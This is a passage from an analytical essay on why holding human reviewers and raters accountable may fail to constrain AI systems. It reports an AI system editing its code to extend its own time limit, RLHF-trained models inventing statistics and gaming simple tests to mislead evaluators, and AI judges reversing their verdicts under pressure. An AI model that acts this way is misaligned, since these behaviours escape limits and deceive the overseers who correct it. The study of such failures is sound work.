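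*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. The experiment closest to raters' work is *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020). The researchers hired almost 2,800 online workers for a simple rating task, then offered them a second round in which everyone on a team would get a bonus if at least one member carried on working. Workers were about equally likely to volunteer whatever the size of their team, which went up to 400. They volunteered more when their pay depended only on their own work, so they noticed the chance to free-ride but didn't calculate how many others could do the work.

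This is reassuring about faults that people have already noticed. If ten testers can all see that a model is flattering its users, one of them will probably say so. But everyone in these games knew that a volunteer was needed. A reviewer with an ordinary-looking case doesn't know whether there is anything to report until she checks it, and she has to decide hundreds of times a day whether to check.

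### Two people watching the same machine

Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using the simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, a pilot steered and pressed the buttons while a co-pilot helped watch the instruments, and the experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

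An average of 1.85 out of six is a miss rate of about 31%. Two equally watchful people whose lapses were unrelated would both miss an event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. A difference that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind, but a smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected. The co-pilots also weren't equal partners. They couldn't press the buttons, and they had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to do, meant to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. The experiment is decent evidence that a busy assistant adds little, but weaker evidence about a second reviewer with nothing else to do. In a related NASA experiment with professional pilots, automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but no pilots worked alone for comparison.

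Other experiments have measured the loss of effort directly. In one, 46 people ran a simulated chemical plant, and part of the job was to cross-check an automated process. Those who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked significantly less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. A third group also had a crewmate but knew that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back. This group checked more than the untracked group with a crewmate. In a similar experiment, the two members of a pair together did not make significantly more checks than one person working alone.

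People can also share responsibility with a machine. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or with a robot partner. Given five chances to find a defect, people working alone succeeded 4.2 times on average and those paired with the robot 3.3 times, about a fifth fewer. Companies that use an AI classifier to screen material before a human reviews it should probably expect a similar effect.

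The checking inequality helps explain why tracking matters so much. In the example of a $5 check that catches half of all faults, with one bad output in 1,000 and a 50% chance of tracing a missed fault, keeping a lone reviewer checking required a $20,000 penalty. If a colleague independently catches half of all faults too, and the company investigates only the faults that get past both of them, skipping a check adds half as much to the first reviewer's risk of being penalized. The penalty needed to keep her checking then doubles to $40,000.

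Suppose instead that the company records each person's verdict separately and counts a missed fault against her even when her colleague caught it. Half of her misses then come to light at once, and half of the others come to light later, so the chance of tracing a miss rises from 50% to 75%. The penalty needed falls to about $13,300. The same second reviewer can weaken the first one's incentive or strengthen it, depending on what the company writes down. (A company would presumably impose a smaller penalty for a miss that did no harm, which would use up some of the gain.)

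### Faults that everyone misses

Suppose two reviewers are each as careful as they would be alone. If each misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). A third such reviewer would reduce this to under 3%. Even quite severe loafing wouldn't cancel the benefit of a second reviewer, because two independent reviewers catch more faults than one careful reviewer until each misses about 55%.

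The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that reviewers miss faults independently of each other. Suppose that 15% of faults are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the screen doesn't show the patient's allergies. A reviewer who misses 30% of all faults then misses that 15%, plus about 18% of the faults she could have seen.

| Reviewers | Faults all of them miss, if misses are independent | Faults all of them miss, if 15% are invisible |
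|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% |

No number of reviewers can get below 15%. The company would do better to spend its money on adding the allergies to the screen than on more than one reviewer.

In practice, overseers tend to miss the same things, even when one is a person and the other a machine. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the human testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, instead of six. Presumably some dangerous commands look harmless to both. Overseers who lack the same knowledge also tend to miss the same errors. Most of Beck and colleagues' participants failed to correct the figures that required an understanding of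 emissions accounting, and a second participant with the same background would have been little help.

Reviewers who use the same AI tool are likely to share its mistakes. If two doctors both read an AI-written summary that leaves out a patient's kidney disease, their agreement is little better evidence than one doctor's opinion. A similar problem arises when a second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, because the second may just defer to the first.

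Opposing lawyers are about as independent as a checker can be, since they do their own research, represent a different client and have a reason to embarrass the other side, but they still miss errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs with fabricated citations and quotations. ABA Journal reports that the court refused to award legal fees to the other side because its lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order.

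Adding raters can make the result worse when they share a misconception. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to collect several opinions on each comparison. But if a medical question has a plausible wrong answer and each rater has only a 40% chance of picking the right one, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Collecting more ratings reduces errors from random carelessness but makes a shared misconception look more certain. For such questions, the developer needs one rater who knows the subject and a way to notice when she has a good reason to disagree with the other ten.

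### When nobody can say who is answerable

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging officials individually, by what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. On this view, it is a poor excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. He rejected blaming only whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person knew and could control, and he rejected blaming everyone collectively, because that lets each individual off lightly.

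In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used automated risk scores to decide which families to investigate for fraud, and wrongly drove thousands of them into debt. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?*, the tax authority later blamed political pressure to be tough on fraud, ministers blamed the way officials had implemented the policy, and technical staff said that others had misused their tool. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister of the next government. The resignation held the government collectively accountable, but it did little to establish who should have noticed that the scores were wrong, or who could have switched them off.

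Companies can have the same difficulty even when few people are involved. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the two sides disagree about who decided not to call the police.

When several lawyers sign a brief that cites invented cases, courts hold each of them fully responsible for checking it. In a patent case, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), five lawyers signed two briefs containing quotations and citations that ChatGPT had made up, and none of them had checked. Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas held that no signer could delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a colleague. She set the sanctions according to each lawyer's part in the failure, as Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports.

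| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Drafted most of the text with ChatGPT's help | $5,000, loss of his admission to the court, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at them | $3,000, and an order to describe his firm's checking procedures |
| Senior colleague | Never read them, and was on holiday abroad | $3,000 |
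| Local counsel | Read them on the day they were due, but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior associate | Made small edits, on instructions not to review the substance | None |

The lawyers' sworn statements show unusually clearly how responsibility can become diffused among professionals with a lot to lose. The local counsel relied on the co-counsel and the associate. The associate didn't think it was his place to second-guess a lawyer with 30 years of experience. The senior colleague understood that the co-counsel had overall responsibility. The co-counsel said he had meant to check the citations, and might have thought he already had. The lead lawyer's firm banned AI use, but he didn't explain how it enforced the ban. The court's records also listed a sixth lawyer as active, although he had died in October 2024.

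Robinson's approach resembles Thompson's. She asked what each lawyer did and what each could have done, and she excused the associate from any penalty because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". This settled who should answer for the errors. But all five lawyers already had this duty when they signed, and none of them checked what they were signing, so it was the opposing lawyers who found the errors.

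Judges don't always treat people in the same position alike. In the Delaware case, three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but the magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was the local counsel, who, Law360 reports, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The local counsel in Kansas had also received his drafts on the day they were due, and he had to pay $1,000. In a Mississippi case, the out-of-state lawyers paid $2,500 and $3,500 and the two resident lawyers paid $1,000 each, according to FindLaw. It seems fair for the drafter to pay the most. But if courts accept late delivery as an excuse, lawyers who want to avoid blame have a reason to receive drafts late.

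### Paying or punishing a whole team

If a company can't tell who was careless, it can reward or punish the whole team for its joint result. Bengt Holmström analysed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose a week of careful work takes effort that a reviewer values at $100 and saves the company $500, which it shares equally among the reviewers. The effort is worthwhile for her on a team of four, where her share is $125, but not on a team of ten, where it is $50, even though the team as a whole would be better off if everybody took care.

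Holmström proved more generally that if nobody can observe individual effort and the team divides everything it produces among its members, no way of dividing it can give all of them the right incentive. Someone outside the team can solve this by keeping the money when the result falls short. For example, the company could pay each of ten reviewers a $500 bonus for every month in which no serious fault gets through, and pay nobody otherwise. One person's carelessness can then cost her the whole bonus instead of a tenth of it.

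Suppose each of ten reviewers gets a $500 monthly bonus only if none of them lets a serious fault through. A careful reviewer lets one through in 10% of months and a careless one in 30%. If the bonus depended only on her own record, being careful would be worth $100 a month to a reviewer (20% of $500). Under the team bonus, her care matters only in months when none of the other nine slips up. It is worth about $39 if they are all careful, but only about $4 if they are all careless, which gives her little reason to be careful herself. Group penalties are therefore weakest when most of the team has already stopped checking, which is when a company most needs them.

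### Tracing a model's behaviour to its raters

A company can at least give reviewers separate logins to record who made each decision. But even a perfect record of each rater's choices may not show who caused the model's behaviour, because RLHF trains one reward model on all the choices together.

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a flattering answer with a blunt one, and 600 prefer the flattering one. A reward model that fits these choices will score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If one of the 600 had chosen the blunt answer, the gap would have been about 0.40. Each of the 600 can therefore truthfully say that the model would have learned to flatter people even if she had chosen differently, although together they taught it to.

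The most direct way to measure one rater's effect is to remove her choices and train again. This is expensive, and with thousands of raters the change would often be smaller than the random variation between two training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the effect without retraining. For a dataset of *n* ratings, removing one of them changes the model's error on a test case by roughly

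(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_rating

Here g_rating describes how that rating changes the model's parameters, g_test describes how the test case would change them, and H measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains them. If the two changes are in the same direction, the rating helped produce the behaviour in the test case.

Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters to find the training texts that had most influenced particular answers. The influence was usually spread over many texts. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reward models. Given a small set of examples of a bias, such as a preference for long or sycophantic answers, the method could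 pick out many of the ratings that showed that bias.

For quality control, a developer could use these estimates to rank its ratings by how much they contributed to flattery, then have someone review the top few hundred. But the estimates are too rough to justify punishing anyone. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that in neural networks they often differ from the results of actually removing an example and retraining. The estimates also cover only the reward model, which is just one influence on the finished chatbot.

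Attribution works better for large groups of ratings. OpenAI could partly blame GPT-4o's sycophancy on the thumbs-up signal without identifying any user who had clicked the button. A developer could compare reward models trained with and without the ratings from one vendor, or the ratings collected while one version of the guidelines was in force. If the 600 raters preferred flattery because their instructions told them to reward warmth, the supervisor who wrote the instructions should answer for it. A dated archive of guidelines may be more useful for identifying that supervisor than the best influence estimate.

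### When a second reviewer helps

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence that extra reviewers can work. In Britain, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel often decides when they disagree. Dinnes, Moss and colleagues (2001) reviewed the research and found that double reading detected between 3 and 11 more cancers for every 10,000 women screened. That is a modest number, but each screening round finds only a few dozen cancers per 10,000 women. The conditions are favourable because both readers are specialists, each has to record an opinion, and any disagreement automatically goes to somebody who can settle it.

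Double review also uses time that could go to reviewing more cases. If one reviewer catches 70% of faults, a company with enough staff to review every case once will catch 70%. If it uses the same staff to review half of the cases twice, it will catch 91% of the faults in that half, or about 46% of the total. Double review makes sense once every case already gets one review, or when the company knows where the faults are likely to be. If the riskiest half of the cases contained 90% of the faults, reviewing that half twice and skipping the rest would catch about 82% of the total.

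A Swedish trial called MASAI, with more than 105,000 women, did something similar with mammograms. An AI system scored each one for risk, then a single radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that this found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings than ordinary double reading, which found 5.0. The radiologists could also see the AI's scores and the areas it had marked, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from assigning second readers to the highest-risk mammograms.

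The EU AI Act will require two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications made by systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition software that searches for a face in a large database. The rule has an exception for policing, border control, migration and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. This exception covers many of the uses where a mistake would be most serious. According to the Act's preamble, the two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatically logging their separate verifications can be enough.

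When two people must separately confirm a face match, either can stop a wrongful arrest by refusing, but the police will also lose some correct matches. If each person recognises 90% of true matches, both will confirm only about 81%. The requirement to check separately is the most valuable part of the rule because it discourages one person from simply endorsing the other's opinion. Their errors still won't be independent, because the software picks the most similar face among perhaps millions, and a false match will often look enough like the person sought to fool almost anybody. A second person would add more by checking something other than the face, such as whether the matched person was in another city that day.

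Companies can measure how much their reviewers' misses overlap. If two reviewers each miss 30 out of 100 planted faults, they should both miss about nine of the same ones if they are independent. If they share 25, the second reviewer catches only five of the faults the first one missed. A similar method gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If one reviewer finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's faults. Her 50 are therefore probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 75. The pair found 70 of those. Shared blind spots make this estimate too low, because the method can't count faults that neither reviewer can see.

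This evidence points fairly directly to a design for two reviewers. Each records a verdict before seeing the other's, either can stop the output, and the company tracks each reviewer's misses separately. A named person settles disagreements. This person needs real authority and enough time, or they will become another moral crumple zone, like the Uber test driver who could brake but had no say in how the company ran its tests. The company should also send this person a random sample of cases on which the reviewers agreed, since two reviewers who have both stopped checking will agree on nearly everything.

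Naming a final decision-maker can also weaken oversight, because the first two reviewers may decide that the real check happens later. Keeping separate records and making each person responsible for something specific both make this less likely. The US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026), issued five days before the ruling on the five lawyers, lets the court demand a sworn statement that the filer personally verified every legal authority in a document. A law firm could go further by assigning one named lawyer to check citations and setting aside a day for the work. The others could then follow Robinson's simplest suggestion, that lawyers who haven't reviewed a document don't have to sign it.

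## Why an accountable overseer may still not constrain the AI

Suppose a hospital's reviewer is fully motivated to check AI-written discharge letters carefully. She reads every letter before it goes out, has enough time to do so, and would lose her licence over a serious miss. She works alone, so she can't leave the checking to a colleague. The AI system may still keep making the same mistakes, because the threat to her licence affects only her behaviour.

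### How pressure on a person reaches a model

People can change what an AI system does by changing its training, changing its permissions, or switching it off. Rewriting its standing instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, works like a quick and rather weak form of training. The reviewer's corrections do none of these by themselves. If the system leaves a drug allergy out of one letter in 200 and she puts it back every time, she protects those patients, but the system will still leave it out at the same rate next year.

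Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight (overriding single outputs), systemic oversight (retraining or redesigning the system), and compliance oversight (enforcing legal and contractual duties, which can include ordering a retraining). Different people usually do these jobs. Corrections by the person who overrides outputs affect the model only if somebody collects them and sends them to the vendor, and the vendor trains on them.

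Permissions take effect faster than training, but they work only if the system can't change them. In 2024, Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, according to *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society. A limit that the system can edit is closer to a written rule than to a permission.

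Switching the system off is the most certain of the three, but a hospital will be slow to do that if it no longer employs enough people to write its letters without it.

### Training a model to look right

Raters influence training more directly than reviewers do, but RLHF also rewards a model for wrong answers that raters would approve. For example, training could make a model that is right half the time either more accurate or more persuasive.

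| Illustrative model | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| More accurate | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| More persuasive | 50% | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

Training would favour persuasion here, since it raises approval more than a ten-point gain in accuracy does. More careful raters could reverse this. If they approved only half as many wrong answers (20% of the plain ones and 32.5% of the persuasive ones), the more accurate model would get 62% approval, against 61% for the more persuasive one. So accountability could help, provided that the raters lack care rather than time or knowledge.

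Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people judge the outputs from before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. A correct judgement about a passage earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so the evaluators had a modest financial incentive to be accurate.

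| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the models more accurate. The evaluators were still making an effort afterwards. They used the full three minutes on passages, as they had before, and their time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. The trained models invented statistics to support wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

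Researchers have often treated the results of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but that evidence now looks much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they couldn't tell which answers were right. The software also cut the passages so short that the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, which left it little to learn except how to sound convincing.

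When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings and used a newer model, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't appear, so the first result seems fragile. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen's group told them that the limited information was deliberate, although the paper doesn't mention this.

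The evaluators had the passages, and the trained models still fooled them. How often normal training produces such models remains uncertain. The risk is probably greatest where raters, like those reward models, judge an argument without access to the facts it depends on.

Other evidence suggests the incentive is real. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all became more common on one of its tests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in a public Anthropic dataset tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such preference data changes the trained model's behaviour.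 Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They point out that the known failures in commercial products came from users' feedback, which differs from the judgements of paid raters.

### Asking raters to explain themselves

A company that makes raters justify their ratings may still not catch the bad ones. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 of these trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. One participant, who had compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual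 errors.

Nobody had told the raters that they would be held accountable for their ratings, and a rater who misses a swap may still have chosen well originally. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how a rater reached a decision.

Wu also deliberately reversed some of the choices in a training dataset. With 10% reversed, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would detect. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the choices was enough to halve the average gap between the model's scores for better and worse answers. The damage was much worse when the reversals were concentrated on close calls, where raters are also least sure.

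### Giving raters better tools

If raters lack information, giving them an AI assistant seems a better remedy than threatening them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

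The effect of the help depended on what the assistant showed. When it showed its verdict and reasoning, people did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong. When it showed only search results and quotations, people did better on the sentences it had judged correctly (79.3% compared with 71.3% without help) and no worse on the others. With this second kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

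By a later round, the raters had improved with practice, and the quotations no longer helped them. The fullest version of the assistant, which gave its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its tools still help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a wider range of problems and found much smaller gains. Combining people with the AI model gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and the people right in only 8.9% of cases, and the model's confidence didn't reliably identify those cases. On the problems where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They didn't get significantly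 better at catching its mistakes, which is an overseer's job. Splitting problems into smaller parts helped with some tasks but not with detecting deception.

Those participants were members of the public working on some very hard questions. Specialists may do better, though the results vary. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted, and often left their own ratings unchanged even when they disagreed with the AI. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court documents with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the mistakes they missed.

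### More output than people can review

Even a skilled and well-equipped reviewer can check only a limited amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Developers submit each change to the code as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

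The number of requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of requests before the change and 21% after it.

People at the company did more reviewing in total than before. Even the number of requests with a human comment rose by roughly two thirds (3.1 × 0.21 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.7). But the number with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9). Holding each reviewer strictly accountable for what she approved would not have affected those unreviewed requests.

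It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of requests that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same bugs, or perhaps the human reviewers had never caught many. He and his colleagues warn that reverts are a crude measure, which misses security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Because the company was making many more changes, a steady share also means a larger number of bad ones. Still, the lack of a rise in the share is weak evidence against the view that human review was preventing serious faults.

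The same thing is happening in the companies that build AI models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most of their AI-assisted changes without any explicit review.

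### Right answers from wrong methods

An agent that works through many steps is harder to oversee than a model that writes one answer, because its output may not reveal what it did. Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs four things:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of its intermediate steps as well as its results
- control over its tools, data and permissions
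- the ability to intervene before a small fault becomes a serious one

They found that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect what overseers know and can observe. These controls are of little use if overseers can't tell when to intervene.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed a check of its output. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical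 fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

Ryo also worried about errors in moving data between two programming languages, one of which numbers items from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this difference can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match what the fly was doing.

A reviewer who compared these results with the expected range could truthfully say she had checked them. To check more thoroughly, she would have to follow the agent's steps, which can take longer than the task itself. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Ryo's own solution, which took a biologist's knowledge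 to devise, was to plot the positions of the fly's left and right legs. These should alternate as it walks, so a glance at the graph reveals many problems with the data, though not the one-frame shift.

### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

People who stop doing a task may become worse at judging how well a machine does it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that human oversight "quietly depreciates" as AI takes over the work that keeps experts competent. It asks whether a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would still notice a strategic omission. The article is an opinion piece and states its claim more confidently than the measurements support.

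The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI assistance. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

Lost skill may not explain the drop of about a fifth. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly, though it probably would have if the doctors had got worse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort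 or in the mix of patients. It proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it.

The evidence is firmer that AI can stop people from acquiring skill in the first place. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues report that those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average weren't significantly faster. Code reviewers mostly read code and find bugs, so a company that trains its juniors with AI may run short of good reviewers in a few years.

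*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that radiation oncology staff described losing their sharpness at planning treatments and checking their quality, which one compared to a shrinking muscle. These are their impressions rather than test results. By contrast, raters' unassisted accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiments rose from 75.1% to 82.7% after more practice at checking AI-written sentences. People who really check may keep the skill, while someone who has spent a year clicking "approve" without really checking is in greater danger of losing it.

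Bodkin and colleagues propose testing reviewers' understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who wouldn't be allowed to use AI to answer. If they couldn't explain the design or how the code behaved, they would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and finding enough qualified auditors would be hard. But unlike most forms of accountability, it would have consequences for the system as well as the person.

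### When AI models do the rating and reviewing

Because human attention is scarce, companies increasingly have AI models judge other AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model gives feedback based on written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes these principles as partly replacing continuous human judgement. As a result, fewer people make individual judgements for which they could be held accountable. Responsibility moves to the people who write the principles, choose the AI judge, and decide which cases still go to a person.

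In some ways, this should make accountability more effective. Someone who adds a sentence to the principles may influence every comparison the AI judge makes, whereas a single rater has almost no effect. A company can also measure the sentence's effect by training one model with it and one without it.

It is harder to decide what the person who wrote a principle should have foreseen. A principle such as "be supportive" sounds harmless, but it can do harm when a model applies it to someone who is planning to stop taking their medication. The person who wrote it can also read only a tiny sample of the judgements the model makes with it.

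AI judges have weaknesses of their own. When Wu told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected, nine of them nearly always objected. Some of them relied on rereading their own reasoning to do this, and when one model couldn't, its rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead put explicit social pressure on the models to change a choice, they typically did so about 91% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters to eliminate sycophancy could end up with a judge that is easier to pressure into changing its decisions.

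Jain and colleagues expect that people will still have to write the rules for AI raters and check their work, because human values change and an AI rater might sabotage the process. That leaves humans with a few very consequential decisions. Whoever chooses an AI monitor should have to show how many planted faults it catches, including faults made by a model from the same family, since the monitor may share that model's blind spots.

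### Harm that nobody can undo

A reviewer who misses a bad discharge letter can learn from it, and the hospital can compensate the patient. Neither helps much if a single error does large, permanent damage. Suppose an agent with access to a company's only copy of its records takes 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 would destroy the records. Without review, the chance of losing them within 30 days is about 95%. A reviewer who stops 90% of the destructive actions lowers that to about 26%, but the chance over a year is about 97%.

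The reviewer in this example is much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but punishing her when she eventually misses a fault wouldn't restore the deleted records. The company could have backed up the records, or denied the agent permission to delete anything, for much less than her salary. For harms like this, the most useful thing an accountable supervisor can do is make sure the damage from a missed fault can be undone.

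Some harms are hard or impossible to undo. Nobody can recall a dangerous pathogen once it is spreading, or retrieve a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after strangers have copied them. A flaw in AI-written research code can also end up in a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues note that it may be undetectable there, and removing it requires retraining the model. No developer could fully compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

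The threat of punishment could still deter people in advance, but it is weakest for events that have never happened, because people easily believe they never will. Aviation has learned from its crashes, but an industry can't learn from a disaster it doesn't survive. It makes more sense to penalise people for failing to take precautions, whether or not anything has gone wrong, as licensing bodies already can.

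### The case for putting pressure on developers

Defenders of accountability can reply that this shows only that companies and courts have been putting pressure on the wrong people. The developer, unlike a reviewer, can retrain the model. If faults become expensive through liability, regulation or bad publicity, the developer will change the training, and the AI will behave better even when no reviewer is checking it.

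There is good evidence that developers can change a model's behaviour this way. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, instead of for getting approval from a flawed imitation of human judgement, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The large improvement in Chandna and colleagues' work also came from changes that only a developer could make, including giving the reward model access to the facts. Agarwal and colleagues roughly halved the share of wrong submissions from a code-writing model by adjusting the rewards during training.

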